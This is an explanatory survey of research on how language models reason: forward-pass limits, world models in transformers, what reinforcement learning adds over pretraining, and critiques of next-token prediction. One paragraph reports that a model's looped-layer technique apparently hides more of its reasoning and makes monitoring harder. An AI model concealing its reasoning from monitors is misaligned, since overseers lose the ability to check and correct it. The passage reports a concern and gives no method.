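Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Every model did about as badly as guessing when it had to combine four facts. Gemini's result is less certain than the others because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but thinks there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

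When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three facts perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. Recalling the facts at the right moment therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Recall may also explain why models struggle to combine two invented facts. The network has to recall the second fact in a later layer than the first, and it may be able to do so only for facts that appeared in many contexts in its training data.

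Greenblatt ran a similar test on mathematics in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on older problems from well-known competitions without writing any steps, but it did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised many answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 problems, mostly from a middle-school competition and obscure Hungarian contests. In one, the model had to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems without writing any steps, and 91% when it could write out its reasoning.

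The model's score rose to 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem, and repeating the problem five times helped as much. The extra text contained no new information, but the network could do useful calculations while processing it. The number of layers stayed the same, so the network could do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor about 3.5 minutes. He also estimated that the length of problems models could solve at this rate, measured in human time, was doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are rough, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

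GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may have gone well beyond that trend. Greenblatt described it as a "massive jump in opaque reasoning ability" that seemed to include hard competition problems. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that the model uses looped layers. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so it can take more dependent steps without writing anything down. If the rumours are right, a single pass in Astra is a different kind of computation from a single pass in earlier models, and its scores reflect that difference. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique also makes the model reveal less of its thinking, which would make it harder to monitor.

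### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

The best evidence against the idea that prediction leads to understanding comes from an experiment on planets. Johannes Kepler could predict their orbits accurately from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later explained them with laws that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would make the same advance. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

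The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, using a small sample of true forces. According to Newton, that force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to look for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

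The strange formulas are less informative than they look, because a program that searches for a formula to fit bad predictions will partly fit their errors. The test also requires the planet's mass, which the network could hardly have learned from its training data, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. But the network could have calculated the distance from the positions it was given, and it still failed to learn how force depends on distance.

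Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on Othello. They fine-tuned each network on small sets of examples in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. They then checked whether the network gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for one without pretraining. Four other kinds of network scored higher with pretraining, but all five were worse at telling different boards apart after pretraining.

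When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the boards it drew still implied the right set of legal moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This result is consistent with the accurate probes in the earlier study. Even an error rate of 1.7% per square would leave only about a third of boards completely correct if the errors were independent, and some discs have no effect on which moves are legal.

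### What prediction rewards a network for learning

A network may learn mainly the distinctions that help it predict the next token, which would explain all of these results. In Othello, the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking most of it improves prediction. A planet's past positions are enough to extend its orbit without calculating any force. In the causal experiment, each number in a system affects the answers to many questions, so learning the system itself is a compact way to answer them all.

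Li and colleagues showed that a network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it for a new task, because fine-tuning may teach it a shortcut that ignores what it already represents. The difference matters in practice because networks that did better on Vafa's measures were also better at learning new Othello tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

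If this explanation is right, training on more orbits of the same kind would not lead a network to Newton's law, but training on varied situations might. Forces and masses would help it predict the motion of rockets, colliding objects and pairs of stars of similar mass. Vafa and colleagues cite a study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Data about orbits can therefore be enough to find the law when something else, such as built-in laws of motion, favours the right kind of explanation.

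Ordinary text is more varied than a list of orbits. People use the same fact to explain, calculate, argue and tell stories, and physics books include Newton's law itself. Training on text is therefore more likely to produce representations that a language model can use in many contexts, like Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9. It is still unlikely to do so for facts that matter in only one kind of sentence, so researchers should expect to find shortcuts for those facts that fail on new tasks.

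## How much of the reasoning comes from prediction, and how much from reinforcement learning?

Training on varied text can give a network representations that it uses in many contexts, but the models with the best results in mathematics and programming have also had reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers disagree about what RL adds. Some think it makes a model more reliable at reasoning that it already learned by predicting text, in which case a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly everything that its RL-trained successor can. Others think RL can create reasoning that the base model did not have, in which case the RL-trained model should solve some problems that the base model practically never does.

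The way RL works gives some reason to expect the first result. In GRPO, the usual algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates a score for each answer, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

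Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in answers with a negative one. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of RL can therefore only reinforce solutions that the model already finds occasionally, although what it learns from one problem may help it with another.

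### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained successors, mostly using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
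|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy when it had one attempt at each new problem. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solved more problems than the RL-trained model, and its lead grew as the RL continued. The same thing happened with other models and tests. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

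Some of the base model's successes could be luck. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem, enough for random guessing to get about 64% of the problems right at least once. They therefore read the chains of thought for problems that each model rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems it rarely got right. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL model had one for four of six.

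Someone checking a model's reasoning carefully can still miss an answer that was right by luck. Yue and colleagues print the base model's solution to an AIME problem, which asks how many residents of a town own all four items, as an example of correct reasoning. The model chose a suitable method, but it reached the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancelled out. It added four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The base model also overtook the RL-trained one on programming problems when both had many attempts, and luck is a less likely explanation there because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

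RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. When the researchers made the RL model's token choices about as random as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model.

They found that distillation, which trains a model on text written by another model, did expand what a model could solve. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on chains of thought from its much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. That version beat the base model whether the two had few attempts at each problem or many. Distillation is next-token prediction, so in this comparison prediction added new reasoning and RL did not, although the text it predicted came from a model trained with RL.

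A base model's pass@256 is a less natural limit than it may seem, because small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long solution. Suppose a proof depends on 200 choices and a model makes each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the proof about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99% per choice, it would succeed about once in seven attempts. RL could therefore make a problem that the base model would almost never solve fairly easy, just by making each step more reliable. Yue and colleagues used fairly short training runs and left open whether larger-scale RL would overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL did expand what a model could solve.

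### Learning from a single problem

RL sometimes improves a model's mathematics scores with so little data that it can hardly be teaching the model mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as with 1,209 problems. Training on most of the other single problems they tried also produced large gains. The model improved in every branch of mathematics on the test, including geometry and number theory.

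One training problem that worked well was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The base model could usually solve it up to the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. The rewarded answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the root is about 12.7). The model must have learned most of the mathematics it used on the test before RL began. Part of the gain came from putting answers in the required format. Training that gave no reward and only encouraged more varied output raised the score by 27.4 percentage points.

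Results like these may be peculiar to models that are already good at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) discusses other researchers' finding that several mathematics benchmarks had leaked into the training data of Qwen models. It argues that leaks are not needed to explain such effects, because the same effects appear on logic tasks that showed no contamination, when the model was good at those tasks before RL. Either way, a score that doubles after training on one problem is better evidence about the pretraining than about the RL.

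### Sharpening the base model's choices

If RL mostly makes a model favour solutions to which it already assigns high probability, sampling differently from the model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a method called power sampling. The method takes the probability of each complete answer, raises it to a power such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to one. Likely answers become more likely, and the probability of unlikely ones falls almost to zero.

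Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in language models, looks similar but raises the probability of each next token to a power instead. The difference shows up even in a language with two tokens, a and b, where every text is two tokens long. This is a version of Karan and Du's example, with a power of 2:

| Text | Probability | Probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| ab | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
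| ba | 0.275 | 0.0756 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.0756 |

The squared probabilities of the whole texts add up to 0.163 for those that start with a and 0.151 for those that start with b, so power sampling starts with a 52% of the time. Lowering the temperature squares only the probabilities of the first token, turning 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b into 0.203 and 0.303, so the program starts with b 60% of the time. The lower temperature favours b because b's two mediocre continuations have a higher combined probability than a's one good continuation. In a mathematics problem, b might be a first step that looks natural but never leads to a convincing solution.

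No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes 192 tokens, then the program picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program compares the probabilities of the two versions, corrects for how likely the model was to propose each one, and randomly keeps one, with odds that favour the more probable text. It does this ten times before the model writes the next 192 tokens. The method needed no training and no correct answers, but on MATH-500 it used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

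For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were close to those of RL on mathematics problems:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the base model's sampling temperature produced two-thirds of the gain from RL, and power sampling produced most of the rest. Power sampling also kept the base model's advantage when many attempts are allowed. These results are good reasons to think that, on problems of moderate difficulty, the base model already assigns higher probability to sound solutions, and ordinary sampling obscures this.

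### Borrowing a few tokens from the RL model

Sharpening by power sampling brought no consistent gain on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it did better than ordinary sampling, but no better than always taking the most likely token.

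Both methods had the same limit of 8,192 tokens. Power sampling ended without an answer or got stuck repeating itself more often than the RL model did, so a longer limit might have helped it. On MATH-500, the researchers found that power sampling did help, as Karan and Du had reported, but it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models. The researchers' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left less for power sampling to add.

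They then ran the base model and the RL model side by side. At each step they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens differed, they used the RL model's choice, and otherwise they let the base model pick. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Several simpler changes to the base model did much less:

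| Change to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, and take its own most likely token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Take the RL model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Every answer from the combined system began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. That word alone produced 35% of the gain from RL, presumably because it leads into the way people write when they think a problem through. The later tokens produced more. In some successful answers, the RL model wrote "Wait" after adding up a total, and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

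The RL model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer and the base model hardly ever did, but forcing the word into the base model's answers cut its accuracy by more than half. The base model can check its work but seems to be bad at choosing when to do so. Words like "Wait" were a small part of the difference between the models. In the successful answers to problems the base model had never solved, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

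These answers were about 6,200 tokens long, so four per cent means the RL model made some 250 choices in each. Every choice also changed the text that the base model continued from, and the answers became almost twice as long as the base model's own. The result shows that RL changes few decisions directly, but those decisions could still be hard to learn.

The combined system also did well over many attempts:

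| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the RL model only at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combined system solved more problems than either model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A model can therefore learn useful decisions through RL even if its own pass@256 does not improve, because the loss of variety hides the benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not conclude that RL created solutions unavailable to the base model.

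### Chess moves that the model rarely considered

Chess makes it easier to see what RL changes, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives every legal move. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out reasoning, which listed several possible continuations of the game and then the solution. The continuations came from a pretrained model of the same kind, not from a stronger chess program. Finally, they trained the models with RL, giving a reward of 1 only if the model found every move in the solution.

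Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL. Their ranking by loss nearly matched their ranking by puzzle score after a given amount of RL, with a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. When the computing budget was small, using almost all of it for pretraining worked best. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

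On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on many hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models while pass@1 rose. Shen and colleagues tested whether RL had simply raised all the probabilities to the same power, as power sampling does, but this described the changes only moderately well.

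A model that gives a move a 4% chance will choose it at least once in 16 tries about half the time, so whether RL "discovered" that move depends partly on what "discovered" means. RL makes a practical difference when a puzzle needs several such moves. If the model gives each of three correct moves a 4% chance, it will find the whole solution about once in 15,600 attempts. If RL raises each chance to 50%, the model will solve the puzzle about once in eight attempts.

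After RL, the models considered more alternatives but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five moves. So RL improved their choice among candidate moves more than their ability to search deeply.

### When prediction learns a method but seldom uses it

A model can learn a method from text and still do no better than guessing on most of its attempts. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens with parity, a version of Malach's task in which the model must tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Some examples in the training text included the running parity after each bit, and the rest included only the answer. As in Malach's work, the examples with the running parity are easy to learn from, and those with only the answer are not.

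A model trained by prediction copies the proportions in its data. If a quarter of the examples are worked, it writes out the steps a quarter of the time and is then right. Otherwise it guesses, so its overall accuracy is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50% = 62.5%

When the researchers always took the most likely token instead, the model gave a short answer every time and scored about 50%, even after training on nearly 13 million examples with lists of 50 bits.

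The model starts to use the long method by default once p, the share of worked examples in the data, exceeds 1/3. The first running parity is the first bit, and half of the short answers happen to match it. After the model has written that bit, the relative weights are p for a worked example and (1 − p)/2 for a short answer. Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

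RL gets a model past this threshold quickly. In a simple version, the researchers keep only correct solutions and train the model on them. All the worked solutions survive but only half of the guesses, so the share of worked solutions becomes

p′ = 2p / (1 + p)

A share of 25% grows to 40% in one round, and a share of 1% passes one-third in six. In the experiments, the accuracy of the most likely answer rose from 50% to 100% after very little RL.

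Prediction had already taught the model the method for parity, and RL made that method the default, though someone who looked only at that score would think RL had taught the model parity. The problem here is how often a model uses what it has learned from prediction, but other critics argue that the prediction objective itself makes planning hard to learn.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw much the same with multiplication. Models trained on five-digit problems, a quarter of them with worked steps, went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct after RL. With seven-digit numbers and only 10% worked examples, the models never learned the method during pretraining, so RL had no method to reinforce and failed. When Llama models were trained on school word problems, RL first made them write in the style of the worked solutions, then kept improving accuracy with solutions that looked different.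 Tsilivis and colleagues think the later gains drew on the models' original pretraining.

### Problems that the base model never solves

RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, so Cai and colleagues added a small amount of help. They let a model try each training problem 256 times to find which ones it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote solutions to ten of the rarely solved problems and ten of the never solved ones, and the researchers trained the weaker model on those 20 solutions before continuing with RL. They repeated the process three times, retesting what the model could solve each time.

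Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this curriculum raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 test problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts, the models trained with the curriculum solved 226. They also failed 38 problems that the original models had solved. These counts are rough, since for some models they don't match the paper's accuracy figures.

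The gains are evidence that training can move the limit that Yue and colleagues found, but not that RL can do it alone. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum with ordinary RL but not with fine-tuning on the same teacher-written solutions, so their results don't show how much the solutions contributed by themselves. Lucky guesses also affect the AIME results. Before any of this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 53.3% of the 2024 AIME problems within 256 attempts, although it got none right on the first attempt. Random guessing would pass about 23%. The same model's rise from 73.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500 is more convincing, because many of those answers are harder to guess.

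Ordinary RL had mixed effects on pass@256 in these experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME and lowered Llama's from 20.0% to 10.0%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest an explanation, based on tests with generated arithmetic problems of known difficulty. They found that RL increased the share of problems solved within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. If the problems are too easy, RL makes familiar solutions more frequent, and if they are too hard, the model earns no rewards. Both sides of the dispute could be right about the models and problems they tested.

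### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

RL does not have to come after pretraining, and its reward does not have to depend on an answer key. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward was

log p(next token, given the text and the thought) − log p(next token, given the text alone)

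If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is 0.69, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities. If the thought lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The starting probability, 0.2 in this example, comes from a slowly updated copy of the same model, which predicts the token without a thought.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with one that had more ordinary pretraining on the same text. They later gave every version the same fine-tuning and RL:

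| Model | Mathematics | Science | Overall | Overall after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.4% | 34.5% | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| More ordinary pretraining | 30.8% | 32.0% | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 31.7% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Ordinary prediction brought most of the improvement in mathematics, so the advantage of RLP was mainly in science. On a model with 12 billion parameters, RLP raised the overall average from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its lead in science fell from about 23 points to six after both versions had gone through fine-tuning and RL. Later training could apparently produce much of the same improvement as RLP.

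RLP also makes it harder to separate what comes from prediction and what comes from reinforcement learning. It rewards a thought only if the thought lowers the loss on the next token, so the model learns through RL to predict better, and any gain comes from both.

### What the base model had already read

Most of these comparisons treat the base model as the product of prediction and the later model as the product of RL. This accurately describes how researchers trained them, but the training data for recent base models, such as Olmo 3 Base, often includes solutions generated by other models. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math partly on mathematics generated by an earlier Qwen model.

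Yue and colleagues find that the base model can already produce the RL model's solutions, but it may have learned some of them from text whose quality comes from an earlier model's RL training. Their distillation result shows that this can happen, because training a Qwen model to predict DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought expanded the range of problems it could solve. If developers included similar chains in mid-training, the resulting model would still count as a base model, and later RL would appear to add less.

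Several studies suggest that mid-training makes a large difference. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone, with the same total compute, on the hardest problems outside the range of the pretraining data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which a short period of mid-training on good reasoning data, before fine-tuning and RL, brought substantial gains, particularly in mathematics. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* argues that what a model learned earlier may limit RL at the end of training, so its method teaches the model to reason during mid-training.

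For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers took base models from different points in pretraining and trained them with RL on school word problems. RL worked even on models from early in pretraining. On harder problems, its success depended more on what was in the pretraining data than on model size, and the base model's pass@k was a simple predictor of whether it would work. When many correct solutions were available for each problem, training models to predict those solutions beat RL if models got 8 or 32 attempts per problem. Following that training with RL still gave the best accuracy on a single attempt.

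These results show that the choice of text matters a great deal, but they do not separate the effect of human writing from that of machine writing. The chess experiments come closest. Their models learned from human games, and the continuations in their reasoning examples came from a model trained on the same kind of games. Pretraining loss still largely determined how well the models did after RL, and RL still made some rare correct moves common. Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining loss and later performance in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. However, 30% of that model's text came from the collection used for Olmo 3's mid-training, so it may also have included machine-written solutions.

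Among language models, Google's Minerva is older but clearer evidence of what prediction can teach from human writing, because it learned without rewards and before machine-written mathematics was common. The Qwen models' much higher scores over many attempts are good evidence that prediction can teach a model to reason, but they don't show how much of that reasoning it could have learned from human writing alone.

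## Does the next-token objective block some kinds of reasoning?

Better training text can greatly improve a base model's reasoning, but it would not fix a problem caused by predicting one token at a time. Some critics think next-token prediction does cause such a problem. Their objections are variously to how a model writes, how it learns, and how much the network can compute before each token.

### Do errors compound?

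Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, called language models "doomed" in the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun wrote that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposed systems that plan by predicting the results of possible actions. He made the same claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

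The arithmetic in LeCun's formula is right, but the formula does not describe current models. The smaller gpt-oss model solves 92.1% of the 2024 AIME problems with chains of thought of more than 20,000 tokens. At one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, it would succeed about once in 500 million attempts. Its score would fit the formula only if it made about one error per 240,000 tokens, and it is more likely that many of its mistakes are not fatal.

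The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability r. In a long text, the chance that it is on track at any given point settles at

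r / (r + e)

With e at 0.001 and r at 0.01, this is 91%, and it stays there however long the text gets. A model can recover from mistakes in a chain of thought, because only the final answer has to be right.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. That alone does not make long answers reliable. If errors can occur at only 50 of 1,000 tokens, and each of those is wrong 2% of the time, the whole answer is correct 36% of the time, about the same as before. The concentration of errors helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

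Some tasks leave little room for recovery, because every token of the answer has to be right. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight such tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent errors fitted badly. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise (not the recovery rate above), and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

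accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, it compares as follows with an exponential curve that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length of task | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

On this account, models are more reliable than LeCun's formula suggests up to a certain length, then get worse quickly. Raju and Netrapalli's own formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. They trace the errors to small inaccuracies that add up as the text gets longer. These inaccuracies occur in attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. If they are right, these failures come from an imprecise network, and a more precise one would stay reliable over longer texts.

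### When mistakes breed mistakes

Errors can also depend on one another in a way that makes matters worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. Each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

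The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with over 200 billion parameters. A natural explanation is that the training objective rewards predicting likely text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a transcript full of them.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to favor correct answers over likely continuations, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation.

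In a further test, models received many words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To reach that accuracy, GPT-5 would have to make fewer than about one error per 10,000 steps, if its errors were independent and permanent.

Checking each step can take a system much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model produced one move, and the program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

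1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would have almost no chance of finishing the task without an error if it answered each step only once. If an answer needed a four-vote lead to be accepted at each step, the model would finish without an error about 99% of the time. The researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, so this is evidence about how reliably a model can carry out a plan, but little evidence about whether it can make one.

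Errors compound because a program feeds a model its own output, so this is mainly a problem with how people use the model. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes this from a problem with what the model learned, and notes that a model might have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. Current models still make more mistakes on longer tasks, but the argument that they cannot produce long correct answers is wrong. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 are the clearest counterexamples.

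### A shortcut that hides the need to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan think that there is a deeper problem in training. Their test uses a graph shaped like a star, with a hub and several arms. Each arm is a chain of points, and every point has a random number as its name. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the hub and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the hub to the goal. With hub 7 and goal 4, for example, the links might be

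8→5, 7→3, 9→4, 7→1, 3→9, 1→8

The answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only decision is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 1, and the easiest way to make it is to trace the links back from 4.

When the network is trained to predict the 9, its input contains the correct earlier tokens, including the 3, so it only has to find the link that starts with 3. It can predict the 4 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from those tokens, and only the first step still requires planning. To get that step right, the network has to perform a series of lookups, and training doesn't reward a series that is only partly right. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, it would have to find one combination in 100,000.

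Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 of these graphs. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which is right 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When given a wrong first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end.

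Compounding errors cannot explain this result, since the networks went wrong at the first choice. The task was not too hard for them either, because even networks trained from scratch learned it when the researchers reversed the answers so that the path began at the goal. Some networks also learned the original version on easier graphs when trained to predict the whole path at once, without seeing the correct earlier tokens.

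Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories. A writer may need to decide on a backstory before introducing the conflict it will resolve, but a network that sees both can work out the resolution without learning to plan. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude represented candidate rhymes before it started a line, which is evidence against a general failure to learn planning. Ordinary text apparently contains enough other clues for a large model to learn some planning.

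### Can ordinary prediction solve the star graph after all?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several small changes that let a network learn the task with ordinary next-token prediction. One is to choose the goal from anywhere along the arm, so it is sometimes only a step or two from the hub. Others are varying the length of the arms, hiding some of the earlier tokens, and training on branching trees but testing on stars.

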